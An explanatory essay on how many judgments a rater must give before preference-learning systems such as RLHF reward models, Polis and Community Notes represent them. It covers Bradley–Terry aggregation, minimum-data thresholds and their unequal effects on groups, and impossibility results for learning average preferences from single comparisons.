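# How much data a person must contribute before an AI system represents them

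## What does it take for an AI system to represent someone?

Companies that build chatbots and similar AI systems train them partly on human judgments. They show people, called raters or annotators, two or more answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the system to produce more answers like the ones people chose. Each judgment that one answer is better than another is called a comparison. The best-known form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

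A single comparison reveals little about the rater who made it. The same click could come from carelessness, a view she shares with most other raters, or a settled view that most of them reject. Developers need more answers from her before they can distinguish her own preferences from chance or from the average. How many they need, and what happens to people who give fewer, are partly statistical questions, but they also concern political inclusion because raters' answers help determine how the system will treat everyone who uses it.

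This question matters most to developers who want a system to reflect the differing values of many people, which researchers call pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works and distinguishes three versions of this aim, using the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, the system presents the range of views people hold. Under steerable pluralism, it answers faithfully from a standpoint the user names, such as priority for people with limited mobility. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match how common each view is in the population, so if half the residents want broad expansion, half of its answers favour that. Each version needs evidence of what people prefer, and Wu and Bodhwani insist that developers must also state whose preferences define success.

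### One rater's answers, from collection to scoring

Suppose a religious rater named Rosa compares two replies to the message "I'm struggling with a loss". One offers comfort through faith and the other offers secular reassurance, and Rosa prefers the religious one. The two replies come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which uses them to show how values divide chatbot users.

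Rosa probably works for a contractor. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes contracts of about six weeks in which a data company delivers comparisons in weekly batches, and developers discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. Developers also collect judgments from ordinary users of their products, by showing two answers side by side or offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The form may ask Rosa how strongly she prefers one reply (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but developers usually keep only which reply she preferred.

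Outsiders can seldom find out how many answers each person gave. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. It is also unknown how much the latest models rely on human judgments compared with judgments from other AI systems. Research datasets give some idea of the range of answers per person. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, an average of nearly 1,500 each, but doesn't record which rater made which comparison. PRISM, a dataset built to capture varied opinions, has 1,500 raters and a median of 19 comparisons per person. Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, has 3,603 raters and a median of 67.

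Rosa can choose only among the replies on her screen. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models each write sets of four replies to everyday requests. On average, only 15% of the sets included a reply that reflected traditional values, the category that includes religious belief. The figure rose to 60% when they instructed the models to write four replies with diverse values. If no religious reply ever appears, Rosa could answer any number of questions without revealing that she wants one.

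Her answer may then be filtered out. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected judgments from more than 6,400 raters. Three to five raters scored each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely. If those three were more than two points apart, they discarded the whole item, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. If Rosa marks −3 and three colleagues mark 2, 2 and 3, the dataset records a 2 and Rosa's answer is dropped. This is sensible for a programming question, where the outlier has probably made a mistake, but on a question about grief it removes the view of someone who disagrees.

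Filtering raters still has a justification, because some answers are not preferences and including them changes the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding any opinion, or make one up on the spot. It also reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from two RLHF datasets reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But a filter that measures agreement with other raters cannot distinguish a rater who has no opinion from one who has an unusual opinion.

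The answers that remain go into fitting a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and produces a score. Developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about how values turn into choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the values the rater places on the two replies. If Rosa values the religious reply at 2 and the secular one at 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so she would choose the religious reply about 73 times in 100. If she valued them equally, she would choose each half the time, and with a difference of 3 she would choose her favourite about 95 times in 100. Under this model, a rater sometimes chooses the reply she values less, and does so more often when the two values are close.

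Developers observe the choices and must infer the values from them. They search for the scores that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P over every comparison in the data. Each term in that sum contains a prompt, a winning reply and a losing reply, but nothing that identifies Rosa. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert describes the result as compressing helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, together with the annotator's psychology and culture, into one number.

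### What a shared reward model does with disagreement

Suppose 100 raters answer the question about grief. Sixty prefer the secular reply and forty prefer the religious one, each by a gap of 2, so each rater picks her favourite 88% of the time. In the pooled data, the secular reply wins about 58% of comparisons. A single Bradley–Terry model can fit that rate only with a gap of about 0.3 in favour of the secular reply, as if everybody slightly preferred that reply but often chose the other one. The model therefore represents a stable difference between raters as random inconsistency in one imaginary rater, who resembles none of the 100.

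Training then magnifies the gap. In the usual set-up, the system generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system toward higher scores while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the known solution to this optimization problem, in which training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(score gap / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a system that starts out producing both replies equally often, a gap of 0.3 yields the secular reply about 95% of the time, even though 40% of the raters wanted the other one.

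Researchers treated disagreement as error long before chatbots. Early statistical models of annotation assumed that each item had one hidden true label and that disagreement came from unreliable raters, as the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) recounts. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and found the same assumption in much of the literature. The assumption suits questions with a right answer, but not preferences, which can differ between people without anyone being wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of preference learning, lists differences between annotators among the ways in which real data violate the Bradley–Terry assumption.

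Much of the damage comes from discarding the link between an answer and the person who gave it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the answers but the reward model never receives it. They prove that fitting one model to pooled comparisons ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

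In one example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0, and the last third value medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33 and medium ones an average of 1, yet the standard method ranks medium first. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no quantity of anonymous comparisons reveals the average value across types of user. Just knowing that two answers came from the same person allows an improvement. In the grief example, if each of the 100 raters answered twice, a rater's two answers would match 79% of the time. In a population of identical waverers, they would match 51% of the time. Anonymous data can't distinguish the two populations, because 58% of answers favor the secular reply in both.

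Developers can also combine people's answers before training a model, and how they combine them affects the result. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate five prompt–response pairs each. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases. Training on every rating lowered models' toxicity scores by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority rating and 0.039 for training only on unanimous items. Keeping every rating also leaves more training data, but that can explain only part of the advantage, because averaging the ratings into one label did nearly as well (0.229).

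### Counted, modelled, influential

Whether Rosa has lost anything depends on what her answers were for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters that developers tend to confuse. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Rosa's job is then to guess what the designers would say, and they may overrule her freely. Raters may instead supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, in which case losing Rosa's answer matters if it makes the picture of the community less accurate. Or raters may hold authority, as a kind of "mini-legislature", and then deleting her answer takes away a vote. Coyne holds that such authority requires a random or representative selection of raters and some form of consent from the designers. A contractor's workforce will rarely meet these conditions. Rosa may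 therefore have no right to a say as an employee, but the religious people who will use the system still have a reason to want someone to find out what they prefer.

"Represented" can mean at least three things. A person is counted if her answers enter the total. She is modelled if the developers estimate her own preferences separately from the average. She is influential if her preferences can change what the system does. For example, if a company polls 100 raters anonymously on the default tone of its condolence messages and the secular tone wins by 70 to 30, all 100 raters are counted.

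| Person | Part in the decision | Counted | Modelled | Influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Votes with the 30 | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Never votes; an analyst predicts his tastes from his browsing, for an advertising report | No | Yes | No |
| Clara | Writes the instructions that tell raters what a good message is | No | No | Yes |

Rosa's vote could not have changed this result, but it could have changed a closer one, which is why people do not usually call the losing side in an election unrepresented. When a filter deletes a rater's answers, those answers cannot change any result, however close. A chatbot that models Rosa, learning her tastes and consoling her in religious terms, gives her influence over her own conversations but not over the rules that apply to everyone, such as what it refuses to discuss. Wu and Bodhwani similarly separate personalisation from pluralism, since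 predicting one user's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

### Three ways in which too little data matters

Some developers apply a minimum-data rule, which drops anyone who has given fewer than a set number of judgments. With a threshold of ten, Rosa's nine answers are discarded, but a tenth would make them all count. The rule exists because two or three answers are too few to check whether a rater is consistent. It does little harm if people who give few answers think like those who give many. They may not always do so, because circumstances affect who can take part. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable. The threshold is a political choice as well as a technical one because it determines whom the system represents,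 much as a residence requirement determines who can vote.

Other methods keep everyone but pull the estimate for each person toward an average, more strongly when she has said less. Developers have a good reason to do this. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *One Adapts to Any* that a separate reward model for each user overfits when the user has supplied only a few comparisons, treating accidents in her answers as her tastes. A single shared model misses what is particular to her, and methods that feed a user's history into a shared model fall back on what Cai and colleagues call a "coarse-grained approximation" when that history is short. Rosa remains in the data and may even have her own profile, but after three answers it mostly describes other people. The choice of average is political because it determines whose views stand in for those of a person who has said little.

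Finally, a group can be too small for its opinions to be measured reliably, however much each member says. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two equal groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly, so only checking each group separately would reveal the error. That check requires enough people from each group. A random sample of 1,000 people measures an evenly split opinion to within about 3 percentage points, but a sample of ten only to within about 31. Analysts often leave small groups out for this reason, and Munir and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities by dropping categories with few members. How finely to divide a population is a political decision because it determines which minorities can appear in the results.

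## Which systems set a minimum amount of data, and who falls below it?

Public consultations, social media platforms and research projects set minimums for how much data a person must contribute. These range from five judgments to fifty, and the people who set them rarely justify the exact number.

### Polis: seven votes

Polis is a website for mapping opinion in a large group. An organiser poses a question, participants write short statements in reply, and everyone votes "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements. The software sorts voters into opinion groups and looks for statements that all the groups support. In Taiwan, the vTaiwan project used it to discuss how to regulate Uber and Airbnb.

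Polis does not place participants in an opinion group until they have voted on at least seven statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that participants seldom vote on everything, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. Suppose Dina votes on four of 100 statements. The other 96 entries in her record are averages, which puts her near the centre of the opinion map whatever she thinks. Without the minimum, enough people like Dina would look like a group of moderates.

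Polis partly corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. This multiplies Dina's distance by 5, and that of someone with 25 votes by 2. Without the square root, Dina's distance would be multiplied by 25. Small and colleagues found that version too aggressive, and they think this is because it relied too heavily on a person's first few votes to predict later ones. They therefore use the square root and remove people with very few votes.

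They call the number seven "somewhat arbitrary" and say they tuned it from experience. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains the software, calls it a "magic number" in *Minimum Voting Threshold*, using programmers' slang for an unexplained constant. The threshold is often seven and sometimes stricter, and an analyst can lower it to include people who voted only once. The page gives no figure for how many people the threshold excludes from a typical conversation.

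Leaving Dina out of the groups affects how Polis measures common ground, as well as the picture. Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in another scores 0.72, while one with 90% and 20% scores only 0.18. This protects minorities, because one dissenting group can greatly lower a statement's score. But Dina belongs to no group, so her votes do not affect the score, although other people may still vote on statements she wrote. An AI company that consults the public through Polis adopts this rule unless its analysts change it, and the company should report how many participants the rule left out.

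### Community Notes: ten ratings and a deadline

X uses Community Notes to add context to misleading posts. Contributors write notes, other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm selects which notes the public sees. The system handles about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). A page of the contributors' guide, *Contributor helpfulness scores*, requires a person to make at least ten ratings before their ratings may count. The guide is undated, but *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, November 2026) describes the same minimum.

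The guide's reason is that the algorithm needs enough data to assess how similarly a new rater judges notes to other people. This matters because X doesn't simply count votes. Its algorithm looks for notes that people with different viewpoints both find helpful, and it predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + generosity of the rater + helpfulness of the note + (viewpoint of the rater × viewpoint of the note)

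Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and the viewpoints are positions on a single scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings. A note appears publicly only if its estimated helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is not too far from the middle. Suppose a new rater, Omar, marks one note as helpful. He may be generous to every note, he may share this note's slant, or the note may be good. The algorithm can distinguish between these explanations only by using his other ratings.

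Omar must meet further conditions before his ratings enter the final round of scoring. His ten ratings must be on notes that at least five people have rated. He also needs at least one "valid" rating, made within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the algorithm first gave it a verdict of helpful or not helpful. The note must eventually receive such a verdict. These conditions prevent people from copying a known result, but they also favour contributors who check the site often. Someone who rates notes only at weekends could give many ratings and have few valid ones. Laprevotte writes that a verdict locks two weeks after a note's creation, so a person who takes a month to reach ten ratings may be too late to affect the first notes she rated.

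The guide also requires about two thirds of a rater's valid ratings to match the final verdicts. This condition is hardest on people with little data, even when their judgment is as good as that of people with more. A rater who agrees with the eventual verdict three times in four will fail 44% of the time if she has only two valid ratings, because both must match, but about 11% of the time if she has thirty.

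The public data allow a rough estimate of how many people fall below the ten-rating minimum. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted 133 million ratings by 1,153,498 raters in June 2025, an average of 115 each. To build a simulation, they sampled 10,750 raters from those who had rated at least ten notes. The sampled raters averaged 171 ratings each. If they were typical of raters who met the minimum, and those below it averaged about four ratings, the rule would exclude roughly a third of all raters but only about 1% of the ratings.

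Notes also need a minimum amount of data. Bertani and colleagues report that a note must have five ratings before it can receive a verdict. Beyond that minimum, the scoring formula lowers the estimated helpfulness of notes with few ratings. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note with ten ratings needs adjusted average support of 0.76 to reach the 0.40 threshold, and a note with fifty needs 0.47. This requirement eases gradually as a note gains ratings, whereas the rule for raters changes abruptly at their tenth rating.

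Waiting for more data may achieve little. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed the algorithm's other main tests. About a third would qualify if they attracted more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those at least 180 days old, 69% had received no further ratings from eligible raters after their third day, so their "Needs More Ratings" status was close to final.

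Other platforms have adopted X's algorithm, including Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Truong and colleagues report that neither Meta nor TikTok, which runs a similar programme, gives outsiders access to its data or algorithm, so outsiders cannot check what minimum either company sets.

### Research datasets: from five judgments to fifty

Researchers who study these systems also set thresholds. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) includes only people who rated at least five notes, to ensure "sufficient information" for training, which leaves 406,181 raters. It describes each rater with 200 numbers. X's algorithm estimates only two numbers for each rater, generosity and viewpoint, yet requires ten ratings. The difference between the two thresholds therefore can't be explained by how many numbers each model uses to describe a person.

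For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked each of 1,500 participants to hold six conversations with chatbots and rate the replies. *LoRe* (2025), which proposes a method for learning individual preferences, excludes PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations and keeps 1,286 people. Cai and colleagues apply the same rule and keep 1,287. Both experiments therefore leave out about 14% of the participants.

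The excluded people had said very little. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations, and the 1,287 people with at least six each account for at least 7,722 of them. That leaves at most 289 for the other 213 people, an average of fewer than 1.4 each, and some may have had none. The cut-off therefore mostly separates people who finished the task from people who barely began it. This makes the exclusion easier to defend, since nobody could learn much about a person from one conversation, but the excluded people may still differ from the rest.

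Kirk and colleagues report that some participants departed from the quota of six because they had technical difficulties, misunderstood the instructions or lost count. Technical difficulties could be more common among people with poor connections, and misunderstandings among people with weaker English. PRISM records each participant's age, gender, education, religion, country and proficiency in English, so it would be easy to check whether some groups were affected more than others. In describing their data, neither *LoRe* nor Cai and colleagues explain the cut-off or profile the people it removed.

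Both papers apply a much higher minimum to Reddit TL;DR, a dataset in which paid workers compare two summaries of a Reddit post. They exclude workers with fewer than 50 judgments, which leaves 40 people with an average of nearly 4,000 judgments each. Neither dataset description gives the original number of workers. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) restricts the same data further, training its models on only the five most prolific workers, with 5,373 comparisons from each. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much data such limits exclude. The ten most prolific workers supplied 30% of the comparisons set aside for evaluation, and the top forty supplied 80%.

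*LoRe* and Cai and colleagues test how well their methods work when a person has given little feedback. They do this by taking workers who have given thousands of judgments and hiding most of those judgments, leaving 100 or 150 for each worker in the training group and 50 for each worker the model has not seen before. This is sensible, because the hidden judgments can be used to check the model's predictions. But a worker who has compared thousands of summaries is practised and probably consistent. Someone who stops after 50 may be neither, so the results may overstate how well the methods would serve that person.

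### Reasons to require a minimum

A few answers can easily mislead an algorithm. If two people rate notes by flipping a coin between "helpful" and "not helpful", they will agree on all of three notes one time in eight, and an algorithm could mistake them for people with a shared outlook. They will agree on all of ten notes only one time in 1,024. This is a good reason to be cautious about people with three ratings, but it doesn't justify setting the minimum at exactly ten, because the risk halves with each additional rating and is already down to one in 512 at nine.

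Opinion maps also need some protection from sparse data. If Polis placed Dina using only her four votes, it would either leave her near the centre, where she might not belong, or move her outward on little evidence. Many participants with so few votes could shift the group boundaries and therefore change how Polis describes everyone else.

A minimum can also make manipulation harder, because someone who creates fake accounts must do some work with each one before it has any effect. Truong and colleagues simulated manipulation by raters who deliberately marked down notes they recognised as helpful. X's check on whether raters agreed with final verdicts removed most of these raters when there were few of them. But once they made up about 12% of all raters and always behaved this way, they shifted the verdicts the check relied on, so it stopped working and no helpful notes appeared. A coordinated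 group of about 20% could suppress every helpful note on one side of an issue while leaving the other side's notes alone.

Every rater in those large simulations, including the saboteurs, had rated at least ten notes. The experiment therefore shows how much harm people can do after passing the minimum, not how much harm the minimum prevents. An organised group with a reason to interfere can easily rate ten notes, but an honest person with a passing interest has much less reason to bother.

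These arguments are strongest when a system has to model people. Placing Dina in an opinion group requires several answers from her, but counting her vote on a single statement requires only one, so an organiser could leave her off the map and still include her in the overall percentages. Modelling and counting are harder to separate on Community Notes, because the value of Omar's support for a note depends on an estimate of his viewpoint. Research on personalised reward models has the same difficulty. Finding out what a population wants on average doesn't require a profile of each person, so excluding people who said little needs some other justification.

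### How a cut-off changes the balance between groups

Setting the same minimum for everyone can still remove far more of one group than another. In a hypothetical consultation with two groups of 1,000 people, members of the first group give 12 answers on average and members of the second give 6. Within each group, the number of answers per person follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that happen independently at a steady rate. A proposal has the support of 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, so overall support is 50%.

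| Minimum | Kept from first group | Kept from second group | Second group's share of people kept | Second group's share of answers kept | Support among people kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 7 answers | 954 | 394 | 29% | 22% | 58% |
| 10 answers | 758 | 84 | 10% | 8% | 66% |

With a minimum of ten answers, the second group falls from half of the participants to a tenth, and an evenly divided public appears to favour the proposal by two to one. People in the second group give half as many answers on average as people in the first, but the minimum excludes about 92% of them, compared with 24% of the first group. The difference in exclusion is so much larger than the difference in participation because most of the first group reach ten answers and most of the second do not.

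The cut-off makes an existing imbalance worse. Even without a minimum, the second group supplies only a third of the answers, so a developer who pools all the comparisons, as standard reward modelling does, already gives the group less weight than its size warrants.

The distortion would disappear if 50% of each group supported the proposal. A low threshold can also be harmless when almost everyone passes it. Finding out which case applies requires comparing the people who were removed with those who remained, at least on the few questions the removed people answered.

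A developer who knows each person's group could restore the balance by giving each of the 84 remaining members of the second group about nine times as much weight as a member of the first. Those 84 people would then represent 1,000. Even a random sample of that size would measure the group's 30% support only to within about 10 percentage points. The 84 are also the most talkative members of a group that mostly says little, so their views may differ from the other members' views, and weighting can't correct for that.

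### Who gives few answers

There is little direct evidence about the people below these thresholds, but some of it suggests that they are not a random selection. Language excludes some people, because someone who can't read the statements gives no answers and so falls below any minimum. PRISM recruited participants born in 75 countries, but all of them speak English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans toward white, Western and educated people. Bertani and colleagues studied only Community Notes written in English, although they say that these made up most of the notes in the period they examined.

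Others may fall below a minimum because they get discouraged and stop contributing. Truong and colleagues report that the share of Community Notes authors who were still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. Authors whose notes never appear in public are less likely to continue, and Laprevotte cites evidence that those who succeed with their first note are far more likely to write again. These findings concern authors, and raters may behave differently. If raters also leave when their ratings are ignored, a minimum would tend to exclude people whose ratings already had little effect.

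The economist Catherine Tucker has studied a closely related problem in automated decisions about loans, jobs and advertising. She calls it algorithmic exclusion, and Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, distinguishes it from bias using a standard equation:

Y = Xβ + ε

*Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) is about cases in which an algorithm makes a poor prediction, or none at all, because it lacks information about a person. Debates about bias usually concern a different problem, which is that the weights an algorithm learned from other people can carry past discrimination into new decisions. Tucker gives the example of a credit algorithm that requires five years of formal income history. It cannot assess a worker who has lived on informal or gig work, however reliable she is. This is a minimum-data rule, although the person it excludes loses a chance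 of credit, while Dina and Omar lose a say in a collective decision.

Her evidence suggests that missing data often result from disadvantage. Older and poorer Americans are less likely to have broadband or a smartphone, so they leave fewer digital records. When Boston asked residents to use a phone app that detected potholes, poorer neighbourhoods produced less data because fewer people there had smartphones and generous data plans. The city eventually gave the job to its own staff. The 2020 census also undercounted renters by 1.5%, Black Americans by 3.3%, and Hispanic Americans by an even larger percentage.

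Tucker also describes a test of data brokers, companies that compile and sell profiles of consumers. Researchers recruited 35,000 people and asked 14 brokers to predict their age and gender as they arrived at a website. The most successful broker had a prediction for 14,342 people, and eight brokers had predictions for fewer than 600. This shows that missing predictions are common even in an industry built on personal data. The test is weaker evidence about which people are missing, because the brokers had to match browser cookies to individuals, and some gaps reflect failed matches.

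Some people have produced plenty of data, but it sits in separate records that nobody has linked. Companies often link records by name, address, email or phone number, and Tucker argues that these are less stable for poor people, who move more often and may lose their numbers. Raters could have a similar problem. If someone gives six ratings from one account, loses access to it and gives six more from another, a minimum of ten ratings per account would exclude both accounts, even though the person has given twelve.

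Poor connections, limited phone data and unstable accounts would plausibly reduce the number of answers a person gives, and they are most common among people institutions already tend to overlook. However, none of this evidence measures who gives few ratings to an AI system.

### Tucker's proposal and its limits

Bills in the US Congress refer to "bias, discrimination, and other harms" from algorithms, and Tucker (2025) proposes adding exclusion to that list. Risk assessments would include "representation audits" to identify people who lack the data that an algorithm requires. A credit agency that explains a decision would also have to tell the applicant which information was missing. Tucker does not recommend what an organisation should do once it finds that it is excluding people.

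She expects this to take little work because a computer can easily detect a missing input, whereas detecting bias may require subtle analysis. Her argument applies well to minimum-data rules. Any system that enforces a ten-rating minimum must already count each person's ratings, so its operator could publish how many people fall below it. Describing those people would take more work and require information about the raters, which PRISM has but many datasets lack.

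One objection is that statisticians already know how to fill in missing data, a practice called imputation. Tucker replies that imputation needs some data about the person. It can estimate a missing income from a person's job and address, but many excluded people have no record at all. She adds that companies often don't attempt it. In her research on data brokers, systems with missing data usually returned no prediction. Her reply is convincing for people who are wholly absent from the data, but less so for someone like Dina, who has cast four votes. Polis imputes her other 96 votes, then removes her because the result would mostly describe the average participant rather than her own views.

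Requiring companies to report missing predictions could also tempt them to produce bad ones. Tucker acknowledges this risk but suggests that a bad prediction at least gives investigators something to examine. A developer deciding whether to replace a minimum with poor estimates would face the same choice between leaving people out and misdescribing them.

Some people do not want to be recorded, and for others a record can be dangerous. Tucker discusses a system that US immigration authorities use to find undocumented people, whom missing data protect. She limits her proposal to cases where a prediction would benefit the person, and exempts people who have consciously chosen not to create data. She thinks this exemption also answers the worry that her proposal would encourage mass surveillance.

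The exemption is right in principle but hard to apply. An operator can see that somebody gave only four ratings, but not why. She may have valued her privacy, lost her connection, struggled with the language or got bored. Asking her would help, but it would mean collecting more information from someone who may have stopped to avoid giving more. An operator who wants to respect her choice can make it easy to continue, offer the task in more languages and allow more time, and then accept that some people will still contribute little.

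## What can be learned when each person answers once?

Instead of setting a minimum number of answers per person, a developer could accept one or two from each and recruit more people. A pollster, for example, asks a thousand people the same question once, and the random errors in their answers mostly cancel out. But when people compare AI outputs, some errors remain however many people take part.

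LM Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots, is an early example of many people each answering very little. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that by January 2024 the site had collected 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users, or about 2.7 each. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts more than 3 million votes and puts the participants in the millions, so the average per person has probably not risen. Visitors choose their own questions, so someone who votes three times has usually judged answers to three different questions.

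The site fits one Bradley–Terry model to all these votes, much as developers do when they train a shared reward model. With about 8,000 votes per chatbot in early 2024, the site could measure quite precisely how often each chatbot won. But a chatbot can win more often than its rival even if people value it less on average.

### How the less valued option can win

Suppose people place a value between 0 and 1 on each of two replies, A and B. The Bradley–Terry formula then needs a sensitivity, β, which sets how reliably people choose the reply they value more:

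P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

With β = 5, someone who values A 0.2 more than B chooses A 73% of the time, and someone who values it 0.8 more chooses it 98% of the time. In an example population, 75% of people prefer A by 0.2 and 25% prefer B by 0.8.

| Group | Share of people | Chance of choosing A | Contribution to A's win rate | Contribution to A's average lead in value |
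|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A by 0.2 | 75% | 73.1% | 54.83% | +0.15 |
| Prefer B by 0.8 | 25% | 1.8% | 0.45% | −0.20 |
| Everyone | 100% | | 55.28% | −0.05 |

A wins 55% of comparisons, yet B has the higher average value. A member of the second group cares four times as much about the choice as a member of the first, but her votes are only about twice as far from an even split (48 percentage points compared with 23), because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which 70% of users slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The standard method ranks the first option higher even if the 30% care a thousand times as much.

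Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. Three quarters of people prefer A, so a majority vote would also choose A. B wins only if strength of preference counts. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone who always picks B counts as having a stronger preference than someone who wavers. This can be wrong, since a person may always make the same choice about punctuation but hesitate over how a chatbot should talk to the bereaved, even if they care more about the latter. Shirali and colleagues defend the average as the natural target for a single system that serves many people, but they call the choice of target a social and policy question.

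Single answers do not reveal what the majority prefers either. If 55% of people preferred B by 0.05 and 45% preferred A by 0.16, A would again win 55% of comparisons.

### Why recruiting more people does not help

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would reveal it. With one comparison from each person, and no restriction on how preferences vary, the average value is not identifiable. In the example, A wins 55.28% of comparisons even though the population values B more on average. A would win exactly as often in a population where everybody preferred A by about 0.042. Even a billion single answers would not distinguish the two populations.

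Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much value can be lost this way. Their proof uses a small group with a strong preference for one special reply. With β = 5, suppose 20% of people value that reply at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the remaining 80% value it at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. Votes between any two replies then split almost exactly 50/50 (a tiny adjustment to the group sizes makes the split exact), so the votes can't show which reply is special. But the special reply has an average value of 0.20, and each of the others has an average of 0.08. If the list of replies is long, any method that relies on these votes will almost certainly choose one of the others, which gives people 40% of the value they could have had.

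Gölz and colleagues call the ratio between the best possible average value and the one achieved "distortion". With one comparison per person and a long list of options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and grows roughly in proportion to β. Single answers still have some use, because one voting rule achieves this limit. The rule, maximal lotteries, chooses among options at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would beat the result more than half the time. At β = 5 it guarantees about 40% of the best possible average. For the Borda count, which standard reward modelling follows, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most the square of that limit, or about 6.4. When training must also keep the system close to its starting point, as RLHF does, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

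The problem comes from the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. Gölz and colleagues contrast this formula with an older model in which a person votes for an option with probability equal to the value she places on it. In that model, the vote totals reveal the average values even if each person votes only once.

A second answer helps only if the method uses the fact that the same person gave both. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit applies even when each person makes two or more comparisons, if the method rarely chooses an option that loses to every other option. This property seems desirable in a voting rule, and standard RLHF has it in their basic setting. No method can link a person's answers if the dataset doesn't record who made each comparison, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

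Real opinions can produce the same kind of reversal. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 participants said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They used the answers to estimate how much each of three groups (Republicans, Democrats and everyone else) valued each option. The Borda count ranked the third option first, although it was each group's second or third preference. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value. Shirali and colleagues selected this question as an illustration and had to assume a formula linking answers to values, so the example does not show how common reversals are.

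### When one answer can be enough

The impossibility results apply when preferences can vary in any way. Aouad and colleagues show that one comparison per person is enough to rank options by average value if preferences are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every person who likes an option more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. These differences cancel out, so an option that wins more than half of its comparisons with another also has the higher average value. Economists often make this assumption, for example by modeling tastes with a bell curve.

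Their sign estimator finds scores that agree with as many individual votes as possible, rather than scores that reproduce the win rates. They tested it on simulated people modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. It reversed the population's true preference in 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for the standard method.

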